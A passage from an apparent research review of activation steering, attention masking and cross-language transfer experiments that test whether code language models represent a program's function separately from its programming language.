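Zeroing neurons can break a model's ability to write Go, but a function such as "add the digits" may have no neurons of its own. Steering avoids this problem, because the vector that a researcher adds can change thousands of activations at once. It also allows a sharper test of the additive claim. If the formula of Christensen and colleagues holds, with its separate parts for function, language and strategy, subtracting the state for a digit sum in Java from the state for a digit product in Java should cancel everything except the function:

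$$Z(\text{product},\text{Java})-Z(\text{sum},\text{Java})\approx Z_F(\text{product})-Z_F(\text{sum})$$

Java does not appear on the right-hand side, so the same difference should also turn a digit sum into a digit product in Haskell, even if the researcher estimated it without any Haskell code. If a model instead stored each function separately for each language, a difference estimated in Java would be of no use in Haskell.

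### Steering the choice of language

The language part is easier to test alone. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, gave three models programming problems from the MultiPL-E benchmark as both Python and C++ prompts. They averaged the hidden states over the last few tokens of each prompt and subtracted the C++ average from the Python average. Both sets contain the same problems, so the result is close to the difference between language means that centring removes from embeddings.

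They then added this vector, or its reverse, at one layer while the model answered prompts that named no language. The models wrote mostly Python without steering, but CodeGemma-7B switched almost completely to the chosen language when steered. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also responded strongly, though it moved more readily towards common choices than rare ones, and Llama-3.1-8B responded less. The vectors often worked even when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite language. Stronger steering had more effect until the output became repetitive or incomplete.

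This shows that a single vector can change which language a model writes, but not that the resulting program still does the requested task. Another language model labelled each output by its language, and Rahman and colleagues didn't test the programs, so a C++ program that solved the wrong problem would have counted as a success. The method is also not specific to languages, since it steered models between NumPy and CuPy, two Python libraries, about as readily as between some other pairs.

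### Finding a state to edit

Christensen and colleagues needed a place in the model where the whole task is represented, away from the words that describe it. Each of their prompts has a task description, such as "Write a function in Haskell that returns the product of the digits", followed by a suffix that contains only formatting instructions and is the same for every task. They pad the prompts so that the suffix always starts at the same position.

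As a model reads a prompt, each attention layer computes and caches two vectors for every token, a key and a value. The key determines how much weight later tokens give to that position, and the value is the information they take from it. After the model had read the whole prompt, Christensen and colleagues blocked all further attention to the words that specified the task. The model then had to write the program from the information already stored at the suffix tokens.

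Christensen and colleagues screened 26 instruction-tuned models on 31 tasks in ten languages, or 310 problems per model. The tasks ranged from digit sums to functions that the researchers had made up and defined in the prompt, which the models could not have memorised. A program had to pass six unit tests to count as correct. With the description masked, the strongest coding models still solved a substantial share of the problems, while weaker and older ones mostly did not. The strongest models also tend to have layers that attend only to nearby tokens or that compress earlier text into a running state, and such layers have to pass information forward.

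Where models were available both with and without instruction tuning, masking hurt the versions without it much more, though those versions also needed a different kind of prompt. When Christensen and colleagues added further instructions for Gemma-4-31B, such as particular variable names, the model needed a longer suffix to retain them all.

The steering experiments used the three models that retained the most: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B. They also included RWKV7-13.3B, a recurrent model that compresses all its input so far into a fixed-size state, and Pythia-6.9b, an older model with little training on code, as a control.

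### Estimating the edit in other languages

Let $\bar Z(f,\lambda)$ be the average suffix state over prompts that ask for function *f* in language *λ*. The edit that changes *f* into another function *f*\* for a prompt in language *λ* is

$$\Delta_F[f^*\leftarrow f]=\operatorname*{avg}_{\lambda'\neq\lambda}\left[\bar Z(f^*,\lambda')-\bar Z(f,\lambda')\right],\qquad \tilde Z=Z+\Delta_F$$

A function edit averages differences between functions over languages other than the prompt's. Each difference is taken within one language, so the language part cancels. For comparison, Christensen and colleagues also estimated function edits from the prompt's language alone. Language edits average differences between languages over functions other than the prompt's.

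The edits feature in three tests of increasing difficulty:

- **Transport** changes one function into another. The prompt asks for a digit sum in Java, and the edited state should produce a digit product in Java.
- **Installation** supplies a missing function. The prompt names Java but no function.
- **Composition** supplies both. The prompt names neither a function nor a language, and the researchers add a function edit and a language edit that they estimated separately.

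Suppose the goal is a digit product in Haskell. The function edit comes from prompts such as "digit product in Java" minus "some function in Java", averaged over languages other than Haskell. The language edit comes from prompts such as "digit sum in Haskell" minus "digit sum" with no language named, averaged over functions other than the digit product. No prompt in either set asks for a digit product in Haskell. If a question mark stands for an unspecified factor, the prompt that receives the edits starts with the state $Z_0+Z_F(?)+Z_L(?)$, and adding both edits gives

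$$Z_0+Z_F(?)+Z_L(?)+\big[Z_F(\text{product})-Z_F(?)\big]+\big[Z_L(\text{Haskell})-Z_L(?)\big]$$

The unspecified parts cancel and leave $Z_0+Z_F(\text{product})+Z_L(\text{Haskell})$, the state that an ordinary request for this program would have produced. If the formula holds closely enough, the model should write something like this:

```haskell
solve :: Integer -> Integer
solve n
  | n < 10    = n
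  | otherwise = (n `mod` 10) * solve (n `div` 10)
```

### What the edits changed

In the three selected transformers and in RWKV, function and language edits taken from other contexts achieved most of the effect of edits from the same context. Combining function and language edits also worked well, but adding a third edit for strategy (recursion or a loop) worked much less often. Pythia showed no comparable effect. The paper charts the rates for each model, and each point for function and language rests on 36 trials, which matches four functions in nine languages. Python was never a target language because all the models write it by default, which would have inflated the scores.

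Pythia is a weak control because a model that writes few correct programs will fail the unit tests whatever vector it receives. The other controls are more informative because they use models that can do the task, and apply either vectors of the same length in random directions or edits towards the wrong function.

The four functions are the digit sum, the digit product, the sum of squared digits and the number of even digits. A program for each goes through the digits and accumulates a result, so turning one function into another may require changing only an operator and a starting value. Christensen and colleagues also picked functions that the models could already write with the description masked. The result covers a small family of familiar programs and is little evidence that steering could, for example, replace a digit sum with a graph search.

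Passing the tests also does not require the formula to be exact. When the researchers moved Gemma-4-31B's state in small steps from one function to another, the output changed abruptly. The model kept writing the old function, produced more invalid programs near the boundary, and then wrote the new one. If the boundary lies halfway, an edit derived from other languages that covers only 70 per cent of the distance in Haskell would succeed as fully as a perfect one. The pass rate can therefore be high even if the function part differs noticeably between languages.

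Strategy edits show such differences. Christensen and colleagues took a strategy edit for iteration from Haskell and applied it to Gemma-4-31B while it wrote Java code to sum the squares of a number's digits. When asked in words for iteration, the model wrote an ordinary `while` loop. With the edit, it wrote a helper function that calls itself once per digit, takes the running total as a second argument, and returns the total when no digits are left.

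The program is correct Java, but it passes a running total from call to call, as a Haskell programmer would usually do instead of writing a loop. Christensen and colleagues therefore correct the formula by adding a strategy term that also depends on the language. This term explains why strategy edits worked better when they came from the recipient's own language. The earlier worry about the digit sum, which is structured differently in Haskell than in Python, was justified at least for strategy.

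The result also depends on the choice of model. In Mistral-Small-3.2, the same edits at the suffix largely failed. When the description was visible, the edits were too weak to override it, and when it was masked, the model wrote much worse code in general. Christensen and colleagues argue that such models may hold the same information elsewhere, for instance in the description tokens or in the code written so far, but steering at the suffix cannot confirm this.

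A separate measurement is consistent with the idea that the middle of the network represents a program's function. The researchers had each model write 20 programs in every language and divided the variance of its activations between function and language. In the selected models, function accounted for more of the variance than language in the middle layers, but less in the layers before and after. In Pythia, language accounted for more in every layer. The pattern in the selected models resembles the rise in similarity that Yin and colleagues found in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen.

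### A synthetic language with a known answer

To see how such a state could arise, Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences. One of three "functions" generates a pattern of the symbols 0, 1 and 2, and one of eight "languages" then turns the symbols into tokens. In one function, for example, every third symbol is usually the sum of the previous two, modulo 3. The models receive only the tokens and learn to predict the next one.

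The argument for a shared state is that it needs fewer dimensions. Suppose 20 languages each need 5 dimensions of their own, and the functions need 10. A network that stores the functions separately for each language uses 20 × (5 + 10) = 300 dimensions. A network that stores them once can make the same predictions with 10 + 20 × 5 = 110.

The researchers trained one kind of transformer whose layers attend only to the current token and the seven before it, and another whose layers attend to the whole sequence. Both came within 0.001 nats (a unit of prediction loss) of the best possible loss. To test composition, the researchers gave the model 36 tokens that contained no information about function or language, followed by a run of blank tokens as the suffix. They masked the 36 tokens and added a function edit and a language edit at the blanks. A trial succeeded if the model's next predictions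 matched both edits.

| | Short attention window | Full attention |
|---|---|---|
| Composition succeeds | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Estimated belief in the right function after the edits | 0.95 | 0.33 |

With three functions, 0.33 is no better than a guess. But the full-attention model also failed when it had read the right prompt and the researchers then masked it, succeeding in only 0.08 of trials. It had stored almost nothing at the blanks, because it could look back at the earlier tokens whenever it needed them. The failed edits therefore don't show that this model lacks a shared representation, only that there is none at the suffix. (The short-window model also had eight layers and the other only four, so the window is not the only difference between them.)

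The experiment shows that next-token prediction can produce separable parts. It is less helpful for telling whether the model relies on abstraction or surface overlap, because the eight languages write 80 per cent of their symbols with the same tokens. A model could learn a function's pattern from these shared tokens and apply it in every language. Repeating the experiment with no shared tokens would show whether the shared state still forms when the languages have only the pattern in common.

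### The English description

A similar problem affects the experiments with real languages. All the function edits come from English descriptions. "Returns the product of the digits" is the same whether the prompt asks for Java or Haskell, so a state that only recorded this phrase would be the same in every language. The edit would transfer perfectly, and the model would then write the program as it does for any English request, even if nothing in the shared part came from code.

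Christensen and colleagues address part of this objection with paraphrases. In their strictest test, they averaged the edit over three phrasings and applied it to a prompt with a fourth. The edits still mostly worked, though less often, and the success rate fell most for edits estimated in the recipient's own language. The researchers suggest that averaging over languages also averages out details of wording.

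The suffix state therefore doesn't depend on the exact words of the description, but it could still represent what the English sentence means. A language model can recognise that "multiply the digits together" and "return the product of the digits" are the same request without knowing how to program, and averaging over phrasings would preserve their shared meaning.

In a further experiment, the researchers built functions from five ways to combine digits, such as taking their sum, product or maximum, and four modifiers, such as squaring or doubling the result. They estimated the edit for a modifier from other functions, other languages and other phrasings, then applied it to a function that they had never used in modified form. The modified program passed its tests in 111 of 160 cases for RWKV7-13.3B, 88 for Qwen3.6-27B, 71 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B and 48 for Gemma-4-31B. Random edits, edits for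 the wrong modifier and unedited prompts never produced the modified program.

In 48 of RWKV's 49 failures, the program contained the modifier but used it wrongly. The edit evidently specified "square" or "double" but not where in the program to apply it. Steering a modifier is finer control than choosing among four complete functions, and it makes it unlikely that the model is just looking up stored programs. But the modifiers also came from English, so the edit for squaring could be the model's representation of the word "squared".

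### Taking the function from a program

If the prompt has no description of the function, the function has to come from code. Christensen and colleagues showed each model a single program in one language, followed by a suffix that asked it to write "the function above" using the same algorithm. They copied the suffix state into a prompt without any example and named a different output language only afterward. The state therefore formed before the model had any information about which language it would have to write.

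They used four functions of a number's digits, which they also used in their test of training on Python alone. Two are ordinary functions, such as the largest digit minus the smallest. The other two are arbitrary and have no common name. One of these, called *kanex*, adds 1 to each digit and sums the results, so 305 gives 4 + 1 + 6 = 11.

Each function has 90 ordered pairs of languages, which makes 360 pairs per model. The researchers attempted a transfer only where the model could still write the target program with the example masked. RWKV has no attention to mask, so for that model they required only that it could write the target program. They also averaged the states from several source languages and tried that average in each target language.

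| Model | Pairs eligible, of 360 | Transfers from one program that passed | Average state, ordinary functions | Average state, arbitrary functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 | 263 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 260 | 248 | 18 of 20 | 13 of 19 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 | 173 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| RWKV7-13.3B | 307 | 307 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Between 93 and 100 per cent of the eligible pairs passed. None passed without an example or with random noise added to the suffix. The eligibility rule raises these figures, most of all for Qwen, which retained enough information for only about half the pairs. This is still much better evidence than the edits from descriptions, because the suffix contains no English words about the particular function. Whatever distinguishes one function from another must therefore have come from the program.

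The transferred state might still store the program's text, which the model then translates. Christensen and colleagues tested this by asking for a program in the same language as the example. With the example visible, the models copied it word for word in at least 35 of 40 cases. After a transfer, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B never did, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B did once, although they wrote correct programs in 32, 18 and 30 cases respectively. These three models evidently keep something less literal than the text. RWKV still reproduced the example exactly in 35 of 40 cases after a transfer, so its perfect score may come from storing the text accurately and then translating it.

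The average states are a better test of a shared component because features specific to one source language tend to average out. For the ordinary functions, the average states worked in 76 of 80 cases. For *kanex*, Gemma-4-31B's average state produced a plain digit sum in all ten languages, although single programs had transferred in 42 of 50 cases. The source languages apparently had the familiar function in common in this model, and the extra 1 was lost. The other three models kept the extra 1 in at least nine of ten languages.

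These functions are still short loops over digits. In many languages their programs share `% 10`, `+ 1` and perhaps variable names, and the state may carry a loose collection of these fragments rather than a verbatim copy or an abstract computation. Renaming the variables would test part of this explanation. A more demanding test would be to show the model two programs with the same words but different results, like the two versions of the greatest common divisor in the earlier test. If the transferred state produced the correct behaviour of each program in a new language, a collection of shared fragments could not explain it.

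### Steering type predictions between Python and TypeScript

Steering vectors can also come from ordinary code on GitHub, without a task description. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied how models predict type annotations, which state what kind of value a variable holds. If the variable `s` holds text, its annotation is written `s: str` in Python and `s: string` in TypeScript. Annotations are optional in both languages, and the model's task is to fill in a missing one.

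The researchers started with programs for which the model, StarCoderBase, predicted the right type. They renamed variables or types, or deleted other annotations, until the prediction was wrong. None of these edits changes what the program does. For each pair, they took the hidden states at the last token before the prediction and subtracted the edited program's from the original's. They averaged these differences to get a steering vector, then added it at five neighbouring layers while the model processed other edited programs.

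The table gives the share of wrong predictions that steering corrected in the model with one billion parameters. Without steering, the share is zero by construction.

| Edits to the program | Python, Python vector | Python, TypeScript vector | Python, random vector | TypeScript, TypeScript vector | TypeScript, Python vector | TypeScript, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
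| Rename variables | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Remove annotations | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| All edits | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

For renamed types, a steering vector from TypeScript or Python works almost as well in the other language as that language's own vector. The model must already have had the information to choose the right type, because the vector cannot contain the answers. One vector corrects many different types in programs it did not come from, and a TypeScript vector leads the model to Python's names for them.

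Steering does little for renamed variables. The Python vector corrects fewer TypeScript predictions than a random vector. Renaming is the edit that most directly separates a variable's name from its use, so this result counts against a broad claim that steering restores reasoning about meaning. Random vectors correct up to 31 per cent of the errors, which suggests that some wrong predictions were only slightly more probable than the correct ones.

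In the published version, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) extended the study to five models from four families. When they combined all the edits, steering in the later middle layers corrected 50 to 60 per cent of the errors in TypeScript. Adding worked examples to the prompt had almost no effect on the same errors. They again found that vectors transfer between the two languages. They concluded that the models have a shared mechanism for predicting types, and that unusual code fails to activate it.

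The vector might partly represent how familiar the code is to the model, in either language. It is the average difference between the original files, which most of the models had seen in training, and edited versions with artificial names such as `Type0` and `__tmp0`. One could check this by computing a vector from edited programs for which the model still predicted the right type. If that vector corrected as many errors as the original one, the effect would have more to do with familiarity than with types.

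Python and TypeScript also look alike at the point where the vector acts, since both write the name, a colon and then the type. PHP would be a harder test because its types are also optional but come before the name.

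## Training in one language and testing in another

Transfer experiments change the model itself, whereas steering changes its internal state for one answer. Researchers train the model on a task in one programming language, the source, and test it on the same task in another, the target. If training on Python improves a model's Haskell programs, the training must have changed something the model uses for both languages.

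Transfer between programming languages is only indirect evidence that a model represents meaning independently of language, because it can have other causes. The model has usually seen the target language in pretraining, so the new training may only bring out an ability it already had. Transfer can also come from surface overlap. For example, a model that learns to associate `total` and `% 10` with adding up digits in Python can apply the same rule to Java without working out what either program does. Most tasks also include English in the problem statement or the answer, and this stays the same across programming languages, so it may account for some of the transfer.

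### Which languages help which

Earlier transfer studies had used at most six programming languages. Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages*, tested up to 41 target languages per task. They fine-tuned CodeT5, an encoder-decoder with 220 million parameters, on one source language at a time. The tasks were detecting clones within a language, predicting whether a program compiles, labeling its algorithmic techniques and repairing damaged code. This gave 58 fine-tuned models and 1,808 combinations of source and target.

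Fine-tuning on another language beat no fine-tuning on every task. That baseline is easy to beat, because a model that hasn't been trained on a task such as clone detection hasn't learned what output the task requires, and it can learn this from examples in any language. Comparing source languages is more informative, since the task is the same for all of them. Kotlin and JavaScript were the best source languages, and C++ was the worst. Transfer worked best when the target was Java or Go and worst when it was C++ or Python. Exposure in pretraining does not explain this pattern, since CodeT5 was pretrained on Python, one of the worst targets, but not on Kotlin, one of the best sources.

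Baltaji and colleagues also trained a model to predict the best source language for each target language, and measured which features of a language pair it relied on. The most important features differed by task. For some tasks they were keywords and names, which suggests that surface overlap between languages helps transfer. Surface overlap may also help in the code repair test, where the researchers damaged programs by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens and scored the repairs by their textual similarity to the original. A model could score well by restoring token patterns that many languages share, for example by adding a missing bracket.

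Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested program writing differently in *Parallel-SFT*. They showed Llama 3.3 70B three solved functions in one language and asked it to complete a function in another. The model often did worse with these examples than with none. Giving no examples is a fairer baseline for this task because the model already knew how to complete functions.

### Training on equivalent programs

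One response to unreliable transfer is to train the model on a form that different languages share. Paul, Glavaš and Gurevych (2024) tried this in *IRCoder* with compiler intermediate representations. Many compilers first translate source code into an intermediate language, and compilers for different source languages can use the same one. A `while` loop in C and one in Rust both become comparisons and jumps, so much of the difference in syntax disappears. They claim in the title that these representations make language models "robust multilingual code generators". The method requires a suitable compiler for each language.

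Wu and colleagues used parallel programs instead, which require no parser or compiler during training. Their starting point was that skill gained in one language transferred poorly to another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Codeforces contest problems by reinforcement learning. The model wrote programs, tests checked them, and training made the successful answers more likely. Training in Go, PHP or Ruby steadily improved the model's programs in that language. Training in one of ten other languages improved its programs in the target language only a little and sometimes made them worse.

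The researchers blame the training data. Ordinary text contains many translations, and the data for Google's PaLM model includes more than 30 million parallel sentence pairs. But code files rarely contain the same program in two languages, and people tend to use Ruby and C++ for different kinds of software.

Their remedy comes before reinforcement learning, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a model learns from example requests and answers. They collected 3,111 programming problems with Python solutions, had the much larger Llama-4-Maverick translate the solutions, and discarded translations that failed the tests. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three mixtures. Each contained the same general text and 142,000 programs for the same 3,111 problems, but distributed the programs differently:

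| Mixture | Languages | Problems covered in each language | Programs in each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single language | 1 | 3,111 | 142,000 |
| Non-parallel | 8 | about 390 | about 17,750 |
| Parallel | 8 | 3,111 | about 17,750 |

The eight languages were Python, C, C++, Java, C#, JavaScript, Bash and Lua. In the non-parallel mixture, each problem appeared in only one of them. The researchers kept Go, PHP and Ruby out of all the mixtures and used them for testing. After training on a mixture, they ran reinforcement learning in C++ alone or Python alone.

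With C++ as the source, the parallel mixture transferred best to Go, PHP and Ruby throughout training, and the non-parallel mixture transferred better than a single language. On the languages included in the mixture, the parallel model with reinforcement learning in Python beat models that had done both stages in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that models learn more effectively in languages with plenty of data. A high transfer score may therefore partly reflect better learning in the source language.

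The parallel mixture also covers eight times as many problems in each language as the non-parallel one, so its better transfer might come mostly from this wider coverage rather than from equivalence. But wider coverage of Python brought no benefit in Python itself, which counts against that explanation. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning in Python, the parallel model solved 12.36 per cent of Python problems per attempt and the non-parallel model 12.47 per cent.

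In this task, the English problem statements and the tests stay the same whichever programming language the model has to write. Training on C++ could also improve its results in Go by making it better at understanding contest problems, even if it has learned no link between the two languages.

Wu and colleagues therefore added a second task, code validation, in which the model reads a problem and a contestant's program and judges whether the program is correct. They trained on C++ or Python submissions and tested on 1,502 submissions in Go, 992 in PHP and 1,150 in Ruby, half of them correct. The trends were similar. This is better evidence of abstraction because correct and incorrect submissions answer the same problem and probably use much the same vocabulary, so words from the problem statement are little help in telling them apart. Other cues, such as a program's length or neatness, might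 still help.

### Whether closer vectors cause the transfer

To see how parallel training had changed the model's hidden states, Wu and colleagues took 312 programs for new problems, each written in Go, PHP and Ruby. They gave the model each program twice in a row and averaged the hidden states over the second copy, where each token's state can depend on the whole program. For each layer, they then computed an adjusted cosine similarity, which is the average cosine of translated pairs minus that of mismatched pairs. This is the contrast described earlier, except that they did not first subtract the average vector of all programs.

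The score therefore still depends on the vector that all programs share. In the earlier digit example, it falls from 0.009 to 0.002 when the common coordinate grows from 10 to 20, so training could raise the score just by shrinking the common vector. The researchers also measured retrieval accuracy, a one-way version of the MEXA score, which the common vector did not affect in that example.

On both measures, the single-language model scored lowest, the non-parallel model higher and the parallel model highest. The three models had similar adjusted cosines in the first and last layers, but the parallel model's were clearly higher in the middle layers. Retrieval accuracy also peaked in the middle layers, whereas Kargaran and colleagues' MEXA scores peaked just before the last layer of the same base model. The two studies used different embeddings, languages and programs, so the source of the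 disagreement is unclear.

Surface overlap could account for some of the gain. All three versions of a test program are translations of one Python original, and the translating model was instructed to follow the original's style closely, so variable names probably survived in most cases. The fine-tuning data came from the same procedure, so parallel training may have taught the fine-tuned model to give shared names more weight in its vectors. Renaming the variables in the Go programs and measuring again would show how much of the gain depends on shared names.

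The training mixtures that brought vectors closer together also led to better transfer, but the data could have caused both effects without one causing the other. The parallel mixture teaches a model to answer one English request in eight programming languages. That skill might help the model carry an improvement from C++ to Go, and the closer vectors might be a by-product. Wu and colleagues suggest only as a hypothesis that closer vectors improve transfer. To test it, researchers would have to change the vectors while keeping the data the same. They could add a training penalty that pulls the vectors of parallel programs together in one copy of the model and pushes them apart in another, then compare how well the two copies transfer.

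Contrastive fine-tuning pulls vectors together in this way and improves code search. Closer vectors help search directly because it ranks programs by comparing their vectors. A model doesn't make this comparison when it writes a Go program, so closer vectors may not help it there.

### Invented functions taught in Python

The models in these experiments had seen many standard algorithms in every target language. If researchers teach a model binary search in Python and it then writes binary search in Rust, it may be recalling a Rust version from pretraining. Christensen and colleagues avoided this by teaching the four digit functions from their single-program transfers, each under an invented name:

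| Name | Definition | Result for 3055 |
|---|---|---|
| `vantril` | Number of different digits | 3 |
| `thulep` | Largest digit minus smallest digit | 5 |
| `kanex` | Sum of the digits after adding 1 to each | 17 |
| `faromin` | The same sum, but counting each different digit once | 11 |

No public Rust file is likely to define a function called `vantril`, so a model can learn what the name means only from the experiment's examples. For each function, Christensen and colleagues wrote nine examples in Python, combining three wordings of the request with three implementations. They trained all of the model's weights for 36 passes over the nine examples and tried three learning rates. They then asked the model for the function in JavaScript, C, C++, Ruby, Java, Go, Rust, OCaml and Haskell.

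The capable models wrote each function correctly in more than one of the nine languages. Pythia, again the control, learned the Python version but did not write the function in other languages, even ones it knew. The researchers aimed only to show that a model can generalise from so little data, so they expect more careful training to improve transfer.

The result shows that the models did not recall a translation under that name, but `vantril` and `thulep` are familiar computations. Counting the different digits in a number is an ordinary exercise that probably appears in their training data in most of the ten languages. For these functions, a model only has to connect a new name with code it can already write, and it might do so through an English phrase such as "number of distinct digits".

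`kanex` and `faromin` are harder because their steps form an arbitrary combination. Even then, a model could recall the Python program it had learned and translate it piece by piece, using correspondences between languages that it learned in pretraining. The incorrect programs might help distinguish these explanations. In the steering experiments, one model's averaged state for `kanex` produced a plain digit sum, without the added 1. If the fine-tuned models' failed attempts in Haskell also left out the 1, the familiar part of the function would have transferred without the new part. Syntax errors would instead suggest trouble with writing Haskell.

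### Describing Ruby functions

The opposite task is to describe a program in English. Yin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to do this, first on Python and Java and then on a smaller amount of Ruby. They used LoRA and placed its trainable matrices, called adapters, only in the concept layers they had identified and in the layers above. If the concept layers hold a shared representation, what the adapters there learn from Python and Java should also help with Ruby.

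They compared the descriptions with the programmers' own using BLEU-4, the version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to four words:

| Training languages | Layers with adapters | Ruby | Go | JavaScript | PHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.80 | 12.57 | 9.76 | 12.21 |
| The tested language | Broad range | 14.80 | 16.23 | 14.36 | 17.28 |
| Ruby | Concept layers | 13.09 | 14.08 | 13.06 | 14.52 |
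| Python and Java, then Ruby | Broad range | 14.66 | 19.08 | 14.05 | 15.46 |
| Python and Java, then Ruby | Concept layers and above | 16.15 | 18.23 | 14.73 | 15.17 |

Yin and colleagues' method scored highest on Ruby, 1.35 points above direct training. But with adapters across a broad range of layers, training on Python and Java before Ruby scored 14.66, slightly less than training on Ruby alone. If the extra languages helped, they therefore did so only in combination with the choice of layers. The Ruby-only model with adapters in the concept layers isn't a proper test of this, because it had no adapters in the layers above. A fairer comparison would train on Ruby alone with adapters in the same layers as the best method.

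The other columns may contain clearer evidence of transfer. As Yin and colleagues describe the training, the methods in the last three rows never used Go, JavaScript or PHP. Training on Ruby alone raised the JavaScript score from 9.76 to 13.06. Both methods that began with Python and Java scored higher than direct training did on Go, but about two points lower on PHP.

Much of this transfer could come from the English in the descriptions and function names. The reference descriptions all come from CodeSearchNet, so a model that learns from Ruby how long they are and how they usually begin will match more of their wording in JavaScript too. A model can also rely on a function's name, describing `digit_sum` as "Returns the sum of the digits" without reading the rest of the function. Repeating the test with meaningless function and variable names would show how much the adapters had learned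 about reading code.

### Languages that models have barely seen

Transfer is harder when the target language is nearly absent from pretraining as well, because the model must get the syntax from somewhere else. Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026) take up this problem in *Syntax without Semantics*. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows a limit of general programming knowledge, using FORM, a specialised language for symbolic algebra. The tested models ranged from 8 billion to 756 billion parameters, and without FORM's documentation none of them wrote a single syntactically valid program on a benchmark that depends on the language's own idioms.

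The largest models did better on self-contained tasks that resemble symbolic programming in general. Under a strict output check, GLM-5.3 solved 7 of 22 such tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 8, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved 9. They may have seen a little FORM in training, or may have guessed enough of its syntax from similar languages.

One would expect these failures from a model that has a shared component but no language component for FORM, because it could represent the computation but not write it in FORM. However, a model without any shared component would appear to fail in the same way, because a program that does not parse has no output to check. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) found that syntax errors are the main reason models fail in languages absent from their training data.

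Constrained decoding could help separate the two possibilities. At each step, it limits the model to tokens that the language's grammar permits, so the finished program is syntactically valid. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* leaves this for future work and notes that grammar rules do not supply a language's library functions or conventions. Tasks that need only arithmetic and loops, such as the digit functions, would largely avoid that problem. If a model's constrained programs passed their tests in a language it had never seen, its earlier failures would have been due to syntax, and the algorithm would have transferred.
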